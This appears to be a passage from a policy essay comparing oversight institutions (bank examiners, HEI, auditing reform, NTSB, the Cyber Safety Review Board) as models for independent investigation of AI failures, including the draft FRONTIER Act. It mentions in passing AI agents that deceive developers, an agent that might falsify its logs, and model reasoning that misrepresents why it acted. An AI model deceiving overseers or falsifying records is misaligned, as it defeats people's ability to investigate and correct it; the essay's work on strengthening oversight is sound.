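Beim relied mostly on interviews conducted after a disaster, when the warning signs may have seemed more obvious than they had been at the time. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides more systematic evidence. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining the bank on a fixed schedule and use the same rating scale. The federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as the state examiners did. Both had legal powers, so the difference must come from something else, such as who employs the examiners and what their employer cares about.

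This evidence suggests that a developer's consent is only one of the problems with embedding. If Congress gave METR's team the powers of bank examiners, its six members would still spend every working day among Anthropic's staff. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit how attached they become, though each new team would need time to learn the developer's systems. Colleagues who never visit the developer could also have the final say on the report.

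METR can publish its findings, which gives it an advantage over bank examiners. American law generally keeps examination reports confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. Examiners can work in secret and still be effective because they can order a bank to change. METR has no such power and depends on publication to have any effect outside the company, so redactions weaken its work far more than they would weaken an examiner's.

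### Independence by permission

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar arrangement a few years earlier, when it let outside academics study how its platforms affected people during the 2020 American election. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over their papers' conclusions, but Meta's own staff handled the raw data.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that it should not be a model for future work with companies. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed them to be. They also understood too little about Meta's systems to know what to ask for, and Meta had little incentive to tell them everything.

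In one of the experiments, the researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one and found no significant effect on political polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment to reduce misinformation around the election. The researchers may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual. If so, the results could mislead readers about how Facebook usually works, even if all the data were accurate.

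Embedded evaluators could run into the same problem. A developer that knows outsiders are studying a training run may monitor it more closely than usual or fix problems faster. That would be good for safety, but the evaluators would learn little about runs that outsiders don't study. OpenAI has good reason to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run, because a failure there would probably do the most damage. METR could learn more about OpenAI's ordinary practice by also studying a few older runs picked at random, because OpenAI made those records before it knew anyone would ask for them.

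## Separating the investigator from the paymaster

A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose which ones to admit, limit what they study and dismiss them. Several industries have tried to take those choices away from companies while still making them pay for the evaluation.

### Levies, lotteries and rechecks

In the simplest design, companies pay into a common fund. An agency picks an investigator at random for each job, the fund pays a fixed fee, and a second team repeats some of the work without warning. The company can no longer choose the investigator or set the fee, but it keeps whatever control it had over the evidence.

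That hardly mattered in Gujarat, where auditors could measure a chimney's emissions themselves. The trial there cut false reports of compliance by roughly 80%, and the state regulator adopted random assignment for its own audit scheme in 2015.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to apply the same idea to bond ratings. A board would have assigned complex bonds to rating agencies, so that issuers could no longer pick the most generous one. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to study the idea, and the SEC never set up the board.

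Lotteries also have a drawback, which is that an investigator who gets work by lot has no commercial reason to do more than the minimum. The researchers in Gujarat could pay bonuses for accuracy because they had remeasured some of the readings. An agency that commissions reports on AI failures would have to judge quality some other way, probably by giving a second team the same records.

### The Health Effects Institute

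For over 45 years, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, has taken money from both a regulator and the industry it regulates. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, traces its origin to a 1977 law that made vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and both came to use research to defend their positions. They founded HEI in 1980 to produce results that both would believe.

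The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on HEI's board. The board appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. One chooses studies by open competition, and the other reviews every result. HEI publishes all the results with the reviewers' commentary. Sponsors can influence the priorities in its five-year plans, but Greenbaum, who was HEI's president, writes that they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. HEI takes no policy positions, because its board fears that people would read later findings as a defence of earlier positions.

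The best test of this design came after the EPA set new air quality standards in 1997. The standards relied on two studies linking fine particles to early death, which industry groups and some lawmakers doubted. HEI organised a reanalysis with access to all the underlying data. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) recounts that the reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings. Vehicle makers had helped fund HEI, yet its work supported a regulation their allies were fighting. This is only one case, described by HEI itself, but a captured institute would have avoided such a result.

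The reanalysis is also a precedent for AI because outsiders examined confidential records held by someone else without exposing the people in them. But the original researchers had agreed to hand the records over. HEI's design leaves sponsors little control over staff, methods or publication, but HEI has no power to obtain evidence from anyone who refuses.

HEI's funding has become less balanced. Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page describes the money from the EPA and vehicle makers as "typically" balanced. In the year to June 2025, though, EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.30 million to $2.22 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.25 million. The EPA's share of the two therefore fell from 45% to 30%. (The EPA also paid $5.14 million under separate contracts for energy research, so it still supplied more than half of HEI's total income.)

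In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years, an average of $3 million a year, according to HigherGov, a database of government grants. If industry keeps paying what it does now, the EPA's share will recover only to about 36%.

One sponsor can upset the balance of funding just by paying less, even if nobody is trying to influence a result. HEI spent about $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, which it can't do for long with $5.9 million in net assets. A compulsory levy would be safer than contributions that each side can cut.

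Having many sponsors protects HEI from any one company. It lists 19 vehicle and engine makers, and even if they supplied all the industry money, the average one would provide about 2% of HEI's income. A fund for AI investigations might have only five large contributors, each providing a far larger share of its income.

HEI mostly studies questions that affect a whole industry, such as whether ozone harms the heart. An AI investigator may have to conclude that one named company was reckless, and that company will have a much stronger motive to interfere.

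### Auditors after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let American companies pay their own auditors but was meant to make those auditors harder to influence. Congress passed it after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. Directors who are independent of management must hire the auditor and set its pay. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Listed companies fund the oversight board through a compulsory fee, which they can't reduce by switching auditors.

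These rules weaken the company's control over staff and money without removing it. Partner rotation shortens the time one partner can hope to keep the client, but not the time her firm can. Regulators considered making companies change firms too, but dropped the idea.

Inspections show that many audits are still poor. In 2023 the board found that about 46% of the audits it inspected lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. In 2024 the figure was about 39%. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct.

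The inspections also proved vulnerable. A few years after the board inspected KPMG and found many problems, staff at the firm obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect next. Some of the information came from a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. Rechecks work only if the firm being checked doesn't know in advance which reports the second team will pick, and people who want to work for a firm shouldn't choose which of its reports to check.

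A public overseer can also lose political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate.

### Laboratories outside police control

In 2009 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended taking public forensic laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors. A laboratory run by a police chief competes with patrols for money, and its analysts may come to see themselves as part of the prosecution's team. The committee wanted Congress to create a national institute that would pay states and cities to separate their laboratories from law enforcement. Congress never created it, and many laboratories still belong to law enforcement agencies.

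Houston made the change on its own. Its police laboratory had to stop DNA testing in 2002 after an audit found serious errors. In 2014 the city moved forensic work to the Houston Forensic Science Center, which has its own board. Police officers no longer hire, promote or dismiss the analysts.

The center also tests its analysts by mixing fake cases in with the real ones. It submitted more than 900 fake samples between 2015 and 2018, and the analysts recognized only about 50 as fake. Hidden tests are much more informative than announced ones, in which analysts may take unusual care. An agency that oversees AI investigators could test them the same way, using transcripts with known faults.

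A laboratory that is independent in this way still depends on the city, which also pays for the police. Its independence also means little if the police decide which evidence reaches its analysts. Houston partly addressed this second problem by placing crime scene investigators under the center too, so the center's own staff collect much of the evidence. AI developers have not accepted a comparable arrangement.

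### One funder, or a few donors

Meta instead funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, through an irrevocable trust. The company put $130 million into the trust in 2019, so it can't withhold money from the board over a decision it dislikes.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) gives a founding member's account of Meta's Oversight Board. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts. In one recent case, the board made Meta restore a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. Meta can ignore the board's broader recommendations, but the board tracks and publishes what Meta does about them.

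Meta remains the trust's only contributor, so the trust protects the board only until the money runs low and the board needs Meta to pay again. The writer insists that this hasn't compromised the board, citing its members' public criticism of Meta, but wants an industry-wide fund so that the board no longer depends on one company. Such a fund seems right even if every decision so far has been fair.

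The trust also gave the board no way to find out what Meta had not told it. In 2021 the board complained that the company, then called Facebook, had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Journalists with leaked documents had revealed how large the programme was. The board had secure funding and freedom to publish but still lacked an important fact about the company it was judging.

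An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's money, but its donors can decide which questions get attention. Donors who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe may readily pay for research on agents that deceive their developers. They may be less interested in a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, even if the chatbot is hurting more people this year.

Epoch AI depends heavily on its main donor, Coefficient Giving. The foundation also sponsors HEI's global work, but HEI could do without that money much more easily, because all its nonfederal grants and contracts, excluding the main industry contributions, made up less than 4% of its total income. An endowment would give an evaluator more freedom than annual grants. An evaluator that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $250 million to spend $10 million a year.

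### Proposals for AI

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental regulation and health, and applied their lessons to AI. They concluded that requiring audits would probably not be enough to hold companies accountable. Much depends on who may audit, what access the law gives auditors, who oversees them and what happens after a bad result. The later disputes about METR's access support this conclusion.

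In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, published a proposal for auditing frontier AI developers that describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors have limited access and rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest, their conclusions should hold even if the company is trying to deceive them. Readers could use such a scale to tell a brief review from a thorough one, which they can't do if they are told only that an independent auditor checked the company.

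Fathom, which Freedman runs, promotes licensed independent verification organisations. In this model, the government sets the goal, private bodies propose ways of testing whether a developer meets it, and an official licenses those whose methods look adequate. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than Congress could update a statute, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work is poor. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King also prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law.

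Fathom's proposal combines flexibility about methods with letting the developer choose its own verifier. The case for flexibility is strong, because nobody in 2024 would have written a test for hundreds of agents sharing a message board. But a verifier can be flexible about methods without being chosen by the developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that included such licences. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the head of a federal AI standards centre would have issued them. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would have a new under secretary of commerce issue the licences.

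The bill creates two separate checks:

- **A yearly compliance audit.** This applies to developers that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years. An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework.
- **Continuing verification.** This applies to developers that have earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years. A licensed verifier judges whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months.

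In both cases the developer chooses and pays the outsider. For the compliance audit, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. For verifiers, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to future regulations. The bill does require verifiers to show independence from the AI industry, which will be awkward for an organisation that depends on AI developers' fees.

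The audit and verification sections don't provide for assignment by lot, rotation or protection from dismissal.

The bill does much better on publication. A verifier must send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, and must describe any material limits on its access. The developer publishes the report with its own redactions, which it must describe and justify. Officials can challenge a redaction that seems too broad, and the under secretary may read the full text before deciding. But the public can't use freedom of information law to get the complete report.

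On paper, the verifier also has stronger access than METR has ever had. A developer must promptly give its verifier the unredacted records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The maximum penalty is about 22% of daily revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion over three years, but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion a year. The larger company might prefer to pay the penalty rather than reveal something seriously damaging.

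Compliance auditors could face restrictions like those on the Hugging Face inquiry, because the bill lets a developer stop them from copying or removing records, or taking notes.

After a serious incident, the under secretary can order an extra assessment of whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded. But this assessment is mainly an audit, and the bill doesn't require anyone to reconstruct what happened. A verifier that had approved the safeguards a few months earlier would also be reviewing its own work. The under secretary should therefore use a different verifier, which the bill's wording seems to allow.

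The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* page showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor had pushed for the committee to take it up that month and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

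States have moved faster. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of large AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing such requirements, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 315 among the laws the Act targets. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but if its audits proved weak, states could not require better ones.

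### Shopping for a lenient verifier

When developers choose their verifiers, they can look for one that will approve them. This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each has a 30% chance of approving a borderline safety framework. If an agency assigns one by lot, the developer has a 30% chance of approval. If it can sound out all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one will approve is

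1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

This assumes that the verifiers judge independently. If they share methods and training, the developer gains less from looking around, but it still gains.

The FRONTIER Act requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves plenty of room for honest disagreement. A verifier who expects AI to cure several diseases will accept more risk than one who expects mainly better advertising. Both could defend their judgments, but the developer would prefer to hire the first. Over time, lenient verifiers would get more work, and strict ones might leave the business or relax their standards.

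Accreditation can exclude verifiers who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts. It is much worse at detecting leniency if the official waits for something to go wrong. Suppose each client of a lax verifier has a 3% chance of a disaster each year, and each client of a strict verifier has a 1% chance. If each verifier covers two developers for five years, the lax one still has a 74% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the strict one, so the official would learn very little from either record.

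The bill would also weaken another deterrent by making licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. A reasonable argument for this immunity is that a small verifier could not survive a billion-dollar claim and might refuse the work. But the verification section sets no fines for verifiers either, which leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent.

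The threat of losing their licences may push verifiers to list every conceivable weakness. A verifier whose clients' models turn out to be inadequately safeguarded can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. Listing everything is therefore the safest strategy, but a verifier that does so may lose the client.

Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to make insurance against AI catastrophes possible. Insurers could then help stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster would want a strict one. This would work best if insurers could refuse to cover a developer whose verifier they distrusted. It would work less well for very large disasters, since an insurer can't lose more than it owns.

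An accrediting official has better ways to oversee verifiers than waiting for disasters. She could have a second verifier repeat a random share of assessments, which the bill lets the under secretary order, and publish how often each verifier finds serious problems. She could also appoint verifiers for fixed terms, or at least make developers explain publicly why they changed verifiers. American listed companies already have to report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

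Revoking a verifier's licence is harder when there are few verifiers. If three organisations serve five developers, revoking one licence could leave two developers without a verifier. Officials might tolerate poor work to avoid that. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, which would at least give some warning.

### A levy on five developers

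A stricter design would take the choice away from developers. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the bill's highest tier. A levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise about $3.3 million a year from each, or $16.7 million a year in total.

METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic used about two and a half full-time people. At $400,000 per person per year, staff for a similar effort would cost about $210,000. AI use would add $400,000, based on METR's estimate for the Hugging Face inquiry, for a total of roughly $600,000. The fund could pay for ten such investigations a year and still have more than $10 million left for rechecks, permanent staff and a reserve. The reserve matters because a developer in financial trouble might stop paying just when its failures need investigating.

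A public agency would accredit six teams. After an incident that met published criteria, it would exclude teams with a conflict and pick one of the rest at random. It would use a random number from a source nobody involved controls, such as a public lottery drawn the next day, so that nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. The developer could object to a team only by showing a specific conflict or security risk.

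Letting the developer veto even one or two investigating teams would do a lot of damage. Suppose three teams are eligible, one is lenient, and one is picked at random. Without a veto, the developer has a one in three chance of getting the lenient team. With one veto, the chance rises to one in two, and with two vetoes it is certain.

The pool could easily run short of eligible teams. OpenAI has admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. If those four were in the pool, a strict rule on prior involvement would leave only two teams to investigate any failure at OpenAI. The agency would therefore need some teams that don't do embedded work, perhaps from universities or engineering consultancies, and could call the embedded evaluators as witnesses.

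The agency would choose the questions from a standing list that covers training and safeguards. Only the agency could dismiss a team, and it would have to publish its reason. For one inquiry in five, a second team would examine the same records without seeing the first team's conclusions. Investigators would have to wait a year or two before working for a developer they had investigated, since the lottery would not prevent developers from offering them jobs.

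The table compares who would control each point under this design and under the FRONTIER Act's system of verifiers.

| Control point | FRONTIER Act | Levy and lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Regular assessments; an official can order extra ones | The agency, under published criteria |
| Scope | The statute, regulations and the verifier's licensed plan | The agency's standing list of questions |
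| Staff | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Chance, after exclusions for conflicts |
| Money | The developer pays its own verifier | Compulsory levy |
| Evidence | The developer, with a duty to give access | The developer |
| Publication | The developer redacts, and officials can object | The agency publishes after considering requests for cuts |
| Follow-up | The verifier judges the developer's response, and prosecutors can seek penalties | The agency sends investigators back to check |

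The developer still holds the evidence. It decides what to record, how long to keep it, which search terms to use when someone asks for it, and whether to keep a failed model available for tests. Even an honest team drawn by lot might see only what the developer had found and handed over.

The Hugging Face inquiry gives a rough idea of how much this matters. OpenAI's own check suggested that METR's early transcripts covered about 25% of the relevant activity. Suppose a decisive piece of evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the full record, that investigators who receive it have an 80% chance of noticing it, and that a team worried about future work reports it half the time. The chance that the public learns of it is

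0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 10%.

If the levy and lottery make the team report everything it notices, the chance doubles to 20%. If the team keeps its old incentives but gets the full record, the chance rises to 40%. Both reforms together raise it to 80%. These numbers are illustrative, and the first two results would be lower if a developer deliberately withheld the worst evidence. But they suggest that reforming only pay and selection would leave most of the problem in place.

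Better records would help. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The FRONTIER Act's audit and verification sections require developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but they contain no general duty to keep agents' transcripts, which Congress could add.

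Developers could also send the agency a daily cryptographic fingerprint of their logs, which is a short number calculated from a file. If anyone altered the file, recalculating the number would give a different result. The agency could not read the logs from the fingerprints, so the developer would not have to reveal any secrets. After a failure, investigators could check that the transcripts they received matched the fingerprints. They would notice if a file had changed or gone missing, but not if the developer had never recorded it or if an agent had falsified it before the fingerprint was taken. Investigators would still need a legal power to demand the logs if the developer refused to hand them over.

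## Public investigation boards with legal powers

Some public investigators can already demand records that a company would rather withhold. The best known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. People who want a public investigator for AI usually cite it as their model.

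### How the NTSB works

When Congress created the NTSB in 1967, it placed the board within the Department of Transportation, which also regulates aviation. A regulator can contribute to an accident, for instance by approving a bad design. When that happened, the board's investigators had to judge their own department. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the NTSB a separate agency. The board doesn't write safety rules, so it can criticise them without having to defend its own work.

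Five members run the board. The president nominates them for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Career investigators gather the evidence and draft the report, and the members vote on it.

The investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records and test the wreckage without an invitation. If a company or a witness refuses to cooperate, the board can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and ask a federal court to enforce it. METR had to accept the dates OpenAI set for the Hugging Face inquiry. A board with these powers could also have demanded the transcripts from the following week, though it would still have needed to know which records to ask for.

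By law, the NTSB must establish the "probable cause" of an accident. The board's members vote on the wording, which involves the same value judgments as any other choice of causes. Reports usually also list contributing factors, so readers can see what else the members considered important.

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. By the board's own count, recipients adopt roughly 80% of its recommendations, but the ones they don't adopt can be important. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, require changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA instead let the manufacturer arrange repairs voluntarily. In 1974 the same type of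 door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

A board that gave orders would become a regulator, and would sooner or later have to investigate an accident that its own orders had helped cause. A duty to answer in public is a reasonable compromise, provided somebody else has the power to act.

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A pilot may feel blamed by a finding that they misread an instrument, but the investigators attach no penalty to it.

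The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report "in a civil action for damages" resulting from a matter in the report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court threw out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. Lawyers can often still use the facts. According to Cranfill Sumner's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court*, courts admit at most the factual portions and never the NTSB's finding of probable cause.

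### The party system

The NTSB doesn't employ enough specialists to understand every aircraft, train and pipeline, so it relies on experts from the organizations involved. Under its party system, an airline, a manufacturer or a union can join an investigation if its staff or products were involved and it can supply useful technical experts. Lawyers and insurers can't join. The experts work in groups led by NTSB staff. They see the evidence as it comes in, check the factual reports and may propose findings, but they don't take part in the board's analysis.

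The manufacturer helps investigate its own product, which is an obvious problem, and accident victims are mostly left out. In AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, a lawyer for the private pilots' association complains that pilots and their families are rarely parties to investigations. They usually can't see the evidence until the investigation is over, while manufacturers are routinely asked for input on the final report.

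RAND, a research organisation, examined the system at the NTSB's request and published its criticism in 2000. It found that parties who expected to be sued had a conflict of interest, and that the NTSB's staff were too overworked to check everything the parties told them. It recommended that the board get more help from universities and government laboratories with no stake in the result. The inquiry into the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800 is a good example of the problem. The NTSB did not receive a 1980 Boeing study of heat around the fuel tanks of a military 747 until 1999. Boeing may have overlooked the study, but it was highly relevant to a fuel tank explosion.

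RAND's criticism applies most strongly when one party knows far more than the others. After a typical airline crash, the airline, the aircraft maker, the engine maker and the pilots' union all have experts, and each would prefer the fault to lie elsewhere. If the engine maker's engineers excuse a broken turbine blade, the aircraft maker's engineers have a reason to object. The party system therefore has some of the benefits of partisan investigators while giving every party the same evidence.

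An AI failure may involve fewer parties with relevant expertise than a plane crash. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the benchmark's creators would all qualify. Hugging Face has its own engineers and logs, so it could question OpenAI's account much better than a crash victim's family can question Boeing's. But if a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the developer might be the only party that understands the system. The board would then need outside experts.

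The NTSB can remove a party from an investigation for breaking the rules. In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Tesla publicly pointed to the driver's inattention, stating that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had chosen to leave because the NTSB wanted it to stay silent for too long.

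The NTSB continued the investigation without Tesla because it could still compel the company to provide evidence. In its 2020 report, the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier and that the driver had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's way of checking whether drivers were paying attention. A voluntary investigator in a similar dispute with Tesla would probably have lost the evidence as well as the company's help.

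A board would lose more by removing an AI developer from an investigation. A subpoena can produce transcripts and witnesses, but it is less clear that it could make a developer rerun an unreleased model dozens of times under conditions the board chose. A law creating an AI board should therefore require developers to keep the model after a serious failure and to run tests the board requests.

### An automated car in Arizona

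The NTSB has already investigated a fatal failure of an automated system that was still under development. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong.

With Uber's help, the investigators reconstructed what the software had detected. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

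The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

The operator told investigators that she had not been using her phone before the crash. Records from a streaming service showed that the phone had been playing a television programme, and video from inside the car showed her looking down for much of the trip.

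In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Someone who reads only the probable cause will mostly blame the operator, but the full report shows that Uber gave her the tedious job of catching its software's mistakes and did little to check whether she was paying attention.

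The finding about Arizona is a good argument for a separate investigator, since a state transport department would have found that harder to write. Herzberg's family settled with Uber within about two weeks of her death, so a lawsuit would not have produced any of these findings.

Uber's software recorded how it classified Herzberg at each moment, and engineers could look up the rule that made it wait. Investigating an AI agent would be harder in this respect because a language model has no comparable list of rules. It may leave written reasoning, but Anthropic learned from its own incidents that this reasoning can be a poor guide to why the model acted.

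### A cyber board without powers

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a closer precedent for AI. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, on the model of the NTSB, to investigate major hacking incidents. Its 15 original members came from government and from private companies such as Google and Microsoft. They had other jobs and could not issue subpoenas.

Its best report examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the emails of senior American officials. The board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. A think-tank founder replaced the usual deputy chair, a Google executive, for this review because Google competes with Microsoft.

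The review also led Microsoft to correct a false explanation. In September 2023 Microsoft had announced that the key had probably leaked in a file created when a system crashed. It later found no evidence for this and told the board so in November, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board had the effect people hope for from an AI investigator, even though it could not compel anything.

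Microsoft cooperated, however, and had good reason to, because it sells a great deal of software to the government. A company with less to lose could have refused. The board also couldn't choose its own cases. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, but the Department of Homeland Security had it examine a flaw in widely used software instead.

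The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term. This ended their investigation of how Chinese hackers got into American phone companies before it was finished. That wasn't necessarily the aim, because the department dismissed the members of its other advisory committees at the same time. An executive order had created the board, and its members had no legal protection against dismissal.

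### Presidents and the NTSB

The law allowed a president to remove NTSB members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the White House sent one member, Alvin Brown, a short email in May 2025 that ended his appointment immediately and gave no reason, and he sued.

In March 2026 Trump dismissed a second NTSB member, Todd Inman. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House accused Inman of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a requirement to prove misconduct would have been useful because someone would have had to investigate the accusations.

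The Supreme Court has since made that requirement much harder to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, it held 6–3 that Congress can't limit a president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably extends to members of similar agencies that wield executive power. The Court did not fully define executive power, but that power includes carrying out a law "against private parties".

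The NTSB seemed to have a decent case for being treated differently, since it can't regulate or fine the companies whose accidents it investigates. Brown's lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) had argued that Congress could protect members of expert bodies from removal if those bodies don't wield substantial executive power. On October 31, 2026, a federal judge dismissed his case, holding that under *Slaughter* the members do wield executive power and a president can fire them at will. A higher court could still disagree, but designers of a federal AI board should assume that the president will be able to fire its members.

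There is no evidence that either dismissal changed a finding. Career staff still run the investigations, and the board had more than 1,000 open cases when Inman left. But members may now think about their jobs when they vote on a report. The dismissals also weaken the board's insulation from politics, which Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give as one reason companies cooperate with the NTSB.

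AI companies have closer dealings with the White House than most airlines do. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) reported that Trump was considering a deal with Anthropic for military use of its models, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. If a federal board had published a harsh report on Anthropic that month, people might have dismissed it as political retaliation even if its findings were correct, just as they might have put a mild report on a company in favour down to favouritism.

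The Congressional Research Service mentions that Congress could still require a quorum (a minimum number of members before an agency can act) or more than a simple majority for decisions. A quorum requirement would give the Senate some influence, since it could refuse to confirm the president's nominees. But a president could also stop an investigation by dismissing members and not replacing them. The NTSB needs three members for a quorum. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported in August that one retirement would leave it with exactly three unless a new member arrived by October 2. One more dismissal would then have prevented it from adopting reports.

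A better safeguard would be a law requiring the board's staff to publish a factual report on a fixed date, whether or not its members had voted on the cause. The public would then have the evidence even if the president dismissed the members who interpret it. Congress could also require the president to publish the reasons for a dismissal, which wouldn't prevent a bad one but would make it more embarrassing.

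### Government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have more expertise in AI than any accident board, but neither can compel a developer to provide evidence, so they depend on voluntary agreements. Both are also part of government departments that want their countries' AI industries to grow.

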